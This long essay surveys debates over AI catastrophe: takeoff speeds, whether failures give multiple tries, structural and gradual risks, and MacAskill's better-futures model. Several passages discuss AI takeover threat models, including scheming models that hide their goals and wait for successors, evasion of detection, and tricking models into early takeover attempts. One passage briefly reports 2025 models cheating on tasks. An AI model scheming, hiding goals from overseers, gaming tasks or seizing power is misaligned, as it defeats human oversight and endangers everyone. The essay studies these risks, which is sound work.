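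Barak also doubts that any single day will separate AI below human level from AI above it. An AI usually doesn't perform other tasks like a person with the same exam score, so different skills will pass human level at different times. This is a good argument against a single moment of superintelligence but a weaker one against a fatal threshold, because a takeover needs some combination of skills, and AI would still have to gain the last of them on some particular day.

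The people facing these systems will also have AI, both for defence and for research on keeping AI under control. Barak expects many accidents and harmful uses long before any AI is capable, misaligned and unsupervised enough to kill everyone. He notes that the book dwells on nuclear reactors and spacecraft that failed and never mentions the ones that worked.

His sharpest complaint is that the book's view is "anti empirical". Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect results from weaker systems to carry over, so it seems that no result could change their minds. Their view could be true even if it can't be tested yet. But if nothing observable before the threshold counts for or against it, its only support is argument and analogy, which are a weak basis for near certainty.

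Clara Collier bases a similar complaint on the idea's history in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for *Asterisk*. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand. Companies now train AI instead, and the book treats this as a reason to expect alien values, but its conclusion is unchanged. Collier calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the early argument was always that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or how to write a process that would find them. If so, the change in technology gave Yudkowsky less reason to change his mind than Collier suggests.

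Yudkowsky once wrongly predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. By 2025 it had been in that range for a good while. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mostly defends the book but counts this as a major source of hope. He quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who infers that people might use agents in this range for alignment research before anyone builds a strongly superhuman one. But Mowshowitz expects the period to last years, not decades.

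### Many partial measures

The philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed the book as well. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he writes that he sees no good argument for highly discontinuous progress, though AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years. He described his preferred strategy in a comment under Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, and wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow AI down once it starts to speed up its own development.

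He does not object to monitoring AI chips, but he worries that people who hear that only a global halt can work will neglect the easier measures, or decide that everyone is doomed and do nothing. He recalls talking to someone who took the risk of a takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation was unproductive because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and considered that a dumb idea.

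If partial measures each remove a fixed share of the remaining risk, they help more when the risk is higher, so MacAskill's lower estimate of the risk doesn't explain why he favors them. For example, five measures that each remove a tenth of the remaining risk would bring a 20% risk down to about 12%, and a 95% risk down to about 56%. A pessimist who rejects them has to doubt that each would remove that much, perhaps because alignment takes some minimum of understanding and anything short of that is worthless.

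One commenter replied that MacAskill's easier wins weren't wins at all and wouldn't get the risk below 50%. MacAskill had already asked how anyone could be so sure of this, given that the work might include help from AI near human level and extra time gained through deals with misaligned AIs. His question is a strong one, because if nobody knows how much work is enough, any further work might make the difference. The commenter asked in return how anyone could be confident that the work *would* be enough. That doubt is a fair reason to want a halt as well, but it doesn't justify skipping the other work.

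### The gap that remains

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that moving continuously to the point where "failure kills the observer" doesn't change the need to generalise across the gap. He complained that he knew no way to say this without people hearing it as a claim about hard takeoffs.

If someone learning to walk a tightrope raised it by a centimetre a day, a fall would still become fatal at some height. The skills learned lower down would probably be good enough, because a rope behaves much the same at one metre and at ten. An AI, however, might behave differently once it could win a conflict.

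Another commenter asked what exactly would change continuously between an early period, when people definitely don't have to get alignment right to survive, and a later one, when they definitely get only one try to get it sufficiently right. The number of tries is unlikely to shrink from three to two to one, since it is hard to imagine an AI that kills everyone only if people fail to align it three times in a row. The probability that an AI's takeover would succeed could change gradually instead, so there could be an AI for which it is well above 0 and well below 1. But the commenter expected the range of such AIs to be narrow, and thought developers might skip it altogether, because finished models come in discrete steps even though training is continuous.

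Barak answered that people will have handled problems A1 to An before they face An+1, so nobody will go straight from stopping a chatbot giving out a drug recipe to stopping a takeover. His scale runs from a leak of private data, caused by instructions an attacker hid in a text that an AI read, to the death of everyone, and he sees many failures of intermediate size between the two. A critic noticed that Barak accepts the need to generalise and argues only that people will be able to. That seems right, and it leaves a much narrower disagreement than the original one.

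The same critic doubted that current methods can do this, because they make failures rarer without limiting how bad the remaining ones can be. Even if a method cuts failures from 1 in 100 actions to 1 in 10,000, which is a great improvement, a model that takes a million actions a day will still fail 100 times a day. A company can tolerate that while the worst failure is a deleted file, but the same failure rate becomes intolerable as the model gains access to more.

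### The asteroid

Collier wrote that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. People already have spacecraft and much relevant knowledge, but they get only one real shot at deflecting it, because a miss kills everyone. That would be true even if the task closely resembled things they had done before. On this view, today's alignment research is relevant but may be insufficient. Harms also offers the best version of Collier's argument he can think of, in which researchers gain skill on weaker AIs, as a video game player fights minor enemies before the boss. He sees some truth in it, but says that practice on an easier goal doesn't count as a second attempt at the hard one.

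The asteroid comparison shows that the number of attempts and the value of earlier work are separate questions. But it leaves out that people can't choose when an asteroid arrives, whereas they decide when to build the next model and could wait until they had practised more.

Replying in the comments, Collier withdrew her wording about an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement) and agreed that the book doesn't require one, but she still thought it required a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. She also rejected a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over, since the level needed depends on what everyone else has and does. Takeover may also depend on slow laboratory work, and the biologists she had asked were very sceptical that an AI could engineer what the story needs without many rounds of real experiments. AI might therefore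 surpass human experts in a huge range of abilities and still be unable to defeat humanity by itself. If she is right, the fatal threshold is further off than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, which leaves more room before it for attempts that fail.

Collier and another commenter then argued over whether Sable, the AI in the book's story, is a jump. Collier pointed out that Sable learns overnight to modify itself during training and starts to think in a way its makers can't read. The commenter replied that big training runs often combine several new techniques. Within about one generation, OpenAI's models had gained the use of outside tools, a scratchpad for reasoning and large amounts of training data written by other AIs. By that standard, Sable's training run is stranger than most but not implausible. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a trend can look smooth over several years while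 each new model is a visible step up from the one before.

Harms and Collier ended up with fairly similar views. Collier thinks people *might* be fine because progress will be gradual, and says she would agree with a book that claimed only that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. Harms agrees that the book doesn't show that everyone would certainly die.

### Models that wait

Barak pictures a sequence of models, M1, M2, ..., each somewhat more capable than the last, with no clear point at which one becomes AGI. People would get no warning only if some model Mn started acting covertly, cared about nothing except taking over the world, and identified with later models so closely that it waited for Mn+k to make the attempt. He finds this very unlikely. If models develop a tendency to pursue hidden goals, he expects it to change gradually from one generation to the next, so that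 people see it well before superintelligence.

He makes the same point with Bob, the mock dictator from the book's supplement. In reality there would be many generations of Bobs, starting as interns, then managing teams, and perhaps actually running a town and then a province. Every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at some of its other work.

Barak adds that many copies of a model will run at once, so some should get caught. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63%. But copies of one model share the same weights and may all make the same choice, in which case the extra copies add little to that chance. His argument is stronger for models from different companies.

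Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that people will probably be able to study scheming AIs in advance, but described how this could go badly. Let X be the level of capability above which schemers reliably escape notice, and Y the level at which AIs could together take over. Suppose Y is far above X and the AIs are willing to wait for one another. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. Researchers would learn the most from schemers just below X, which are also the hardest of these to catch. If a remedy makes the signs of scheming disappear, researchers can't tell whether it removed the scheming or made the model slightly better at hiding it.

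Barak replied that he still expected useful insights from such research, though one might be that the problem gets worse with scale and has no good solution yet. Greenblatt had himself suggested a partial workaround, training schemers that don't share goals with other AIs and so have less reason to wait for them.

Another commenter considered tricking a model into overestimating its chance of a successful takeover. Suppose that chance rises by one percentage point a day, and the model will try once it estimates 23%. If developers can inflate its estimate by five points, it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. This gives them a real attempt to study, at an 18% risk of losing everything. If the model is waiting for 99%, the same trick only makes it try when its real chance is 94%. The trick is therefore least useful against patient schemers, which give no warning by themselves. Barak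 objected that the model in this example cares only about escaping and taking over, and he expects real misaligned models to show their hidden goals in other ways first.

### What would change their minds

Barak asked whether any evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' expectations. One of them said that either of two developments would shift their expectations substantially, though probably not change their overall view. The first was a near-zero failure rate on safety tests that are within a model's abilities, with models almost never lying in their written reasoning, deleting whole codebases or answering questions they should refuse. The second was a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by later standards. These conditions are demanding, but they answer the charge that no evidence could count, at least for this pessimist.

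*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which fairly continuous progress can end in human extinction. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects progress to be too fast for an AI to scheme against its company, take over a data centre and get caught before another AI succeeds. If he expected such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would agree that people had several opportunities to learn how to control AIs of that strength.

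Barak invited corrections, especially testable ones. He predicted that if the world is heading for extinction by AI, the harm done by AI will grow exponentially for some time beforehand. If the harm stays small, that could mean either that alignment is working or that the schemers have passed Greenblatt's level X. Barak's view is therefore easier to test than Yudkowsky's only while failures are visible.

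People also have to act on the failures they see. Barak concedes that they might explain the failures away, and so have many attempts and fail at all of them. A commenter under Harms's post gave a small example from 2025, when several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sometimes cheated on tasks. According to the commenter, the companies knew this before release but couldn't fix it quickly enough, so they released the models anyway. Collier thought they could have solved the problem if they had made it a priority.

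### Counting response cycles

How much continuity helps depends on how many response cycles people can complete before failures become fatal. Suppose n doublings of capability separate the first visible failures from fatal ones, each doubling takes d months, and a full response takes r months. Then:

number of response cycles = n × d / r

With four doublings and a six-month response, both made up for illustration, the results are:

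| Time per doubling | Time from visible to fatal failures | Response cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 months | 4.7 |
| 3.5 months | 14 months | 2.3 |
| 1 month | 4 months | 0.7 |

Barak has in mind a quadrupling each year in the length of task that AI can do. That is a doubling every six months, which gives four cycles. This is a decent number of chances to learn, though none of them is a second attempt at the fatal case. In the bottom row, failures become fatal two months before the first remedy is ready. Capability rises just as smoothly there as in the top row, but the people who have to respond have no remedy in time, just as if it had risen in a single step. With these numbers, there is less than one full cycle if task length doubles in less than a month and a half.

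MacAskill's best guess is that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. If that shortens a seven-month doubling time by the same factor, the number of cycles drops from 4.7 to between 1.6 and 0.9. MacAskill is one of the more optimistic people in this debate, yet his central forecast is close to the point where continuous progress starts to act like a sudden jump. He also gives much larger accelerations a 10% to 20% chance, and ten years of progress in one would leave about half a cycle.

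AI could also speed up the response. If it sped up every part by the same factor as the research, the number of cycles would return to 4.7. But boards, regulators and courts probably won't work five times faster when research does. If AI makes half of the six-month response five times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the response takes 3.6 months, and the fivefold acceleration in research allows 1.6 cycles instead of 0.9.

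Hidden scheming shortens the useful period. If schemers learn to escape notice one doubling after the first visible failures, only that doubling gives reliable feedback, and even if it takes seven months, it allows just 1.2 cycles. Pausing for three months after each of the four doublings lengthens the period by a year, or two cycles, however fast progress is in between, and raises the bottom row of the table from 0.7 to 2.7. Harms and MacAskill both want people to be able to slow AI development down, though they disagree about a great deal else.

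## The case that the usual pairs leave out much of the risk

Yudkowsky, Barak and most of the others in that dispute have the same kind of disaster in mind, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes power from people. Other writers think much of the risk lies elsewhere. Adding points between "sudden" and "gradual", or between "accident" and "misuse", wouldn't capture these other risks, because they aren't anywhere on those scales.

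### Accident or misuse

People often sort AI risks by cause into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, somebody uses a working system to do harm, for instance by faking a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's situation and incentives in a dangerous way, even if nobody makes a mistake or means any harm.

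Their historical example is the railway. On one reading of the First World War, railways helped start and widen the war even though they worked as intended, because Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about how much this mattered. AI could similarly destabilise nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country find another's missiles and submarines, the second country might feel it had to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve AI weapons.

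Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

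Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest treating such cases like an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set it off. Suppose ten companies are racing each other, and each runs a 10% risk of a serious accident because it skimps on testing. The chance of at least one accident is 65%. If one company eliminates its risk, the chance falls only to 61%, but a rule that halves the risk at all ten lowers it to 40%.

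Someone who relies on the pair, and so looks only for a culprit or a faulty system, will tend to propose ethics codes, better engineering and punishment, and to overlook rules that bind all the competitors at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit that such rules are hard to create, since countries must agree on the problem and on where to draw lines, then monitor compliance and punish violations. But rivals have sometimes managed it, at least for a while, as with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

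The best objection to the idea of structural risk comes from people who like it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective on any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". Its main author later commented under the post that even this was mostly an unnecessary abstraction, and that it is enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all three. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests that nobody was in the wrong. These are fair complaints about the word, and Uber's engineers did choose to switch off the brake, but they don't weaken the case for binding everyone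 at once.

The comments also mention a finer scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. It describes the Uber crash better than either of the original labels. But it grades the fault of one person at a time, so it doesn't cover the railway timetables.

### Sudden catastrophe or none

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that such a catastrophe is by nature a single decisive moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and presents an accumulative hypothesis alongside it, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

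Her example is set in 2040, after years of five kinds of harm: manipulation, insecurity (such as hacked devices and engineered pathogens), surveillance that destroys trust, economic upheaval and violations of rights. Then a cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer know which news to believe. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

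Separate reviews could miss this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the yearly chance of collapse starts at 0.1%, and each of the five harms triples it. The first harm raises the chance to 0.3%, an increase that seems too small for a regulator to address. The fifth raises it from 8.1% to 24.3%, though on its own it would also have raised the chance only to 0.3%.

Kasirzadeh wants central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. People who expect either one sudden catastrophe or none have little reason to set up this shared monitoring.

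She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse would spread everywhere, but a much weaker reason to think it would be permanent, and the world recovered from the pandemic.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a collapse and without any AI seizing power. (Kulveit also made the continuity argument.) The paper argues that people keep large institutions on their side explicitly, through choices such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers can't ignore them for long. As AI takes over more labour and thinking,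 this implicit influence weakens, and explicit influence may not last without it.

In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their role in decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and some of it may exploit their weaknesses. The state can become an efficient AI-run bureaucracy in which citizens hardly take part. These changes reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. Each step can be a sensible choice for whoever takes it, since a company that keeps its human staff may lose to one that doesn't. Even an AI that does exactly what its owner wants can put the owner's employees out of work, so aligning each individual system wouldn't be enough.

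The overlooked strategy is to protect human influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it, limiting how much influence AI systems gain, strengthening people's control, and studying how to keep whole institutions aligned with the people they serve. A tripwire that catches deceptive models would not detect a loss of human influence, because that loss can happen without any model deceiving anyone.

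In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the strongest objection to both accounts. He argues that they include only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people notice, and they organise, strike and vote. In the example with five harms, if public alarm after the third harm led people to repair one harm for each new one, the yearly risk would stay at 2.7%.

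This objection is a bit unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk has a zigzag line to allow for partial recoveries. It is also stronger for the early stages of disempowerment than for the late ones. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and that need would disappear. So resistance could well prevent gradual disempowerment, but it would have to come early, while the harm still looks tolerable.

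Jedlička also shows how a gradual change in technology could cause a sudden one in society. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, the expectation of superintelligence could set off a major conflict before anybody builds it. He calls such a sudden change a "social singularity". Someone who plotted only the abilities of AI systems would see a smooth curve and miss it.

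The review *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that faster disasters may come first. It still describes disempowerment as a major problem for any world that survives them, and identifies no good solution.

### Extinction or survival

Will MacAskill thinks that people could avoid all these catastrophes and still lose most of what the future could have been worth. He makes the argument in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It uses a model with two factors:

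expected value of the future = S × F

S is the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century. F is the average value of the future if people avoid one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) counts a future as nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. "Not surviving" can therefore include an AI takeover that leaves some people alive.

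MacAskill puts S at close to 80% and F at close to 10%, which gives an expected value of 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

The result depends heavily on the two estimates. The first two rows below use Forethought's figures, and the other two use different ones.

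| Chance of surviving (S) | Value if people survive (F) | Gain if survival were certain | Gain if surviving futures were the best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points |
| 0.5% | 10% | 9.95 points | 0.45 points |

Making survival certain would add (1 − S) × F, and making surviving futures the best possible would add S × (1 − F). The second gain is larger whenever S is larger than F. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, whose estimates are near the bottom row, should therefore work on survival even if he accepts the whole model. So should an optimist who thinks that a world without war, poverty or disease would have most of the value of the best one.

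MacAskill doubts that it would be. He thinks a truly great future is a narrow target that later generations probably won't aim for, and that today's idea of utopia might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. Nobody can measure F, and this is the most speculative part of his case.

Splitting futures into two would lose nothing if nearly all of them were either close to the best or close to worthless. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this assumption "Dichotomy" and argues that people should be very unsure of it. (Maxipok is Nick Bostrom's principle of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome.) If someone gives weight both to theories on which the distribution of value has two peaks and to theories on which it has a single hump, the average of those distributions puts a good deal of probability on futures of middling value.

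We also have reason to expect less from a future that people had to save from catastrophe. Forethought imagines two equally likely worlds, a well-run one with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a badly run one with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If people learn that they have just prevented a catastrophe, they have a 95% chance of living in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future they saved is 1.9% rather than the 10% they would have expected beforehand.

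People who think only in terms of extinction or survival tend to neglect work that improves the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill's examples of such work include preventing a small group from taking power, giving AI good values as well as making it correctable, and deciding who governs space and what rights digital minds should have.

MacAskill regards tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would make, as the best argument against him. Most people don't want to die, so clear evidence of danger could prompt many of them to act, but few people worry about moral mistakes in the distant future. A single company can pay for alignment research, whereas rules for space probably need international agreement. Superintelligence might also arrive before any of this work has an effect. On MacAskill's figures, the 36-fold advantage disappears if the same money solves less than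 1/36 as large a share of the problem.

Priorities may be shifting in the direction he favors anyway. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, senses that people who give great weight to the far future care more than they did ten years ago about AI risks other than extinction. One possible reason is that alignment looks more promising, which would raise S and so support the shift. But she also sees plausible social reasons for it, which would not be evidence about the risks.

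### Ethics or safety

The last pair divides the people who worry about AI. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that hers were not "existentially serious". That March, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Researchers who also wanted to reduce AI's harms criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while the industry was already hurting people.

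*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotypes in arguments about AI risk: an "Ethics" camp that cares about bias and inequality today and thinks the causes are social, and an "Alignment" camp that cares about extinction later and thinks the causes are technical. Yet both camps want stronger regulation, distrust companies' promises and worry that design flaws built in now will be hard to remove. People within each camp also disagree with one another, for instance about open-source models. Security specialists, open-source developers and people who want to accelerate AI don't fit either stereotype, and both the political left and right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously.

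This is good evidence that the two camps don't cover everybody, but weaker evidence about how many people fit the stereotypes. It consists mostly of examples, and Bristow and colleagues know of no comprehensive map of opinion.

They also concede one large disagreement. People in the Alignment camp generally expect that somebody will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while those in the Ethics camp think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of the argument about urgency and money follows from this disagreement, which more civil discussion won't resolve. If the Alignment camp is right, treating the two sets of concerns as equally pressing could be a serious mistake.

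The quarrel obscures one strategy, which is to form a coalition for measures that both sides already support. Broad groups have signed letters asking the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act and asking companies to protect independent evaluators. Bristow and colleagues want more such collaborations, and institutions in which different departments handle different concerns. They also suggest testing disputed claims, such as whether the two causes compete for attention, and giving the public more say. They encourage people to become "surprising validators", who publicly admit when the other side is right. People can do all of this without changing their estimates of extinction risk.

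### Why someone might keep the short list

A list of neglected risks can always get longer, but a minister may get to pass only one AI law in a term. A short list of pairs keeps attention on the worst outcomes. Extinction is also binary, since either some people are left or none are, and if none are, the differences among the other futures no longer matter. The same is true in MacAskill's model, where an S of zero makes the whole product zero.

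This is a strong reason to put extinction first, but it doesn't mean the causes of extinction fall into two categories. A race that tempts every company to skimp on testing makes a fatal failure more likely. Governments that have lost public trust will probably respond to failures more slowly, and so complete fewer response cycles before a fatal failure. Someone who cares only about extinction therefore still has reason to worry about structural and accumulative risks. Of the four critiques, only MacAskill's is a case for moving effort away from preventing catastrophe.

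The short list is most likely to mislead when a measure meant to prevent extinction does damage of its own. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gives examples in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). Many people in AI safety long assumed that it would be better to have fewer leading AI projects, ideally just one, because a single project is easier to oversee. Toner accepts that freedom and experimentation are no use to people who are dead. But she thinks that preventing the worst is only a first step, and that people who did it by massively concentrating power would not have succeeded.

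Suppose a single controlled project would raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but would make the surviving futures a fifth less valuable because a few people would end up in charge. If the chance of survival without it is 10%, the project raises the expected value of the future by 60%. If the chance without it is already 80%, the project lowers the expected value by 10%.

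## Hard versus soft takeoff: what the pair combined and what separating it changed

Whether one project or many would lead AI development was part of the takeoff debate from the start. Hanson expected many inventors to transform the economy along the way, while Yudkowsky expected one project to jump ahead in a world that still looked fairly normal. So they disagreed about how fast takeoff would be in calendar time, whether it would be continuous, how many actors would lead, and how much the economy would change before takeoff ended. "Hard or soft" became shorthand for all four questions.

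Speed was oddly the vaguest of the ideas that "hard versus soft takeoff" combined. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Yudkowsky thought the process could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one started counting. Many people would call a takeoff of a few years soft.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classified takeoffs mainly by calendar time and tied each speed to a kind of preparation. If takeoff lasts minutes or days, nobody has time to deliberate, so the outcome depends on what people prepared beforehand. Months or years would leave time to react, but not much time to try different approaches or settle hard disputes between countries. Over decades, governments could build new institutions and test them. Bostrom also described an AI's rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by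 the difficulty of improving it. That is already a continuous framing, though most people remember the three speeds.

A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay objected that neither the start of Bostrom's takeoff, human-level AI, nor its end, superintelligence, is a strategically important threshold. An AI might start improving itself before it matched people at everything, and an AI that outperformed any individual might still be unable to overpower everyone together.

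### Christiano's test

In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

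"Complete" means that Christiano's four years have to be over before the one year starts. If output grows by 3% a year for decades and then doubles in a single year, the four years ending with that year also contain a doubling, since 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 2 is about 2.2. One early reader counted such overlapping periods and so thought the prediction was true by definition.

The historical record partly supports the prediction. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists successive doublings of world output as taking 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. Growth then slowed, and the next doubling took 20 years. No doubling in the list took less than a third as long as the one before it, so going from a 25-year doubling to a one-year doubling without a four-year doubling in between would break the pattern badly. Kokotajlo, who checked the doubling rule against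 older estimates for the research group AI Impacts, describes a case that nearly broke it. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. This happened because output fell between 1100 and 1300. Estimates for the Middle Ages are rough, though, and none of these periods included machines that could do research.

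In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, mainly because people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology slightly earlier.

One counterexample is Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales jump overnight once it does. AI companies, by contrast, want useful products, so they are unlikely to leave such easy improvements unused.

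This is a good answer for abilities that customers pay for. It's weaker for other abilities because, as Christiano noted, features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. No company sets out to sell a model that is good at deceiving its developers, so by Christiano's reasoning that ability could jump while usefulness rises smoothly.

### Growth of 5% a year until the end

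On 14 September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on Discord. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano's view as a continuous ramp-up, with the world already looking "pretty crazy" by the time AGI arrives, and Yudkowsky's as a phase change.

Christiano had described the fast view as one in which growth accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected this description. He expected output to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, so economists would never record a year of 3,000% growth. If people insisted on counting whatever an AI later built from the solar system's matter, he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

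He accepted that powerful systems have precursors. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. But he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have even 10% of the impact, and argued that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Output can fail to keep pace with ability for several reasons. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design is no longer what delays vaccines. Self-driving cars need a regulator's permission, whereas an AI could take over the world without it. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing also has reason to wait until it can hide everything.

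This objection to using output as an alarm is hard to answer. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* develops it further, arguing that the point of no return could come well before growth accelerates, or well after. The objection gives much weaker support to the claim that AI ability itself will jump, since everything in the previous paragraph could happen even if ability rose smoothly.

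There is also an arithmetical problem. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts small, it hardly affects the total until it is nearly as big as the rest. A reply to it calculates that the economy passes Christiano's test if AI can fully substitute for people and its output triples every year. The table below extends that calculation to other growth rates for AI output, with the rest of the economy growing by 3% a year.

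| AI output each year | AI output relative to the rest when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of the whole economy over the four years before | By Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2.5 | 194% | × 3.1 | Slow |
| × 3 | 97% | × 2.2 | Slow |
| × 4 | 49% | × 1.7 | Fast |
| × 10 | 12% | × 1.3 | Fast |

AI output grows at a constant exponential rate in every row, with no jumps. The verdict changes at a growth rate of about 3.2 times a year, even though the technology does not change in any special way at that point. Unlike "hard" and "soft", Christiano's test is precise and people can check it, but it measures economic warning, not whether progress was continuous.

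### Taking the bundle apart

Fast progress can be continuous. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of GANs, a type of image-generating AI. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper made minor improvements on the one before and used more computing power, and no project got far ahead of the others.

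Tom Davidson's 2023 work on takeoff makes the same separation for AI as a whole. His "compute-centric" framework relates AI's capabilities to its computing power and software, and lets AI speed up its own development as it takes over more tasks. Epoch, a research group, coded the model behind his *Takeoff speeds report* and built a playground for it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that he predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. It compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still deadly. Three years is soft on the LessWrong wiki's scale and moderate on Bostrom's. An institution that takes six months to respond to a failure could respond six times in that period.

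A smooth trend also doesn't keep power spread out. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* gives the example of the rifle, which improved a little each decade. European countries that could manufacture rifles still used them to conquer people who couldn't. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a soft takeoff could give one actor a decisive advantage. At today's pace, a one-year lead over a rival amounts to one year of technological progress. If AI made everyone's research ten times faster and the rival still needed a year to catch up, the same lead would amount to ten years of progress at today's pace.

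*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* doesn't completely separate these variables either. It defines continuous progress as progress in line with past trends, then restates this as no single project suddenly pulling ahead of the others. The two can differ, because if someone published a very good new algorithm, every company might jump above the trend in the same month, with none pulling ahead.

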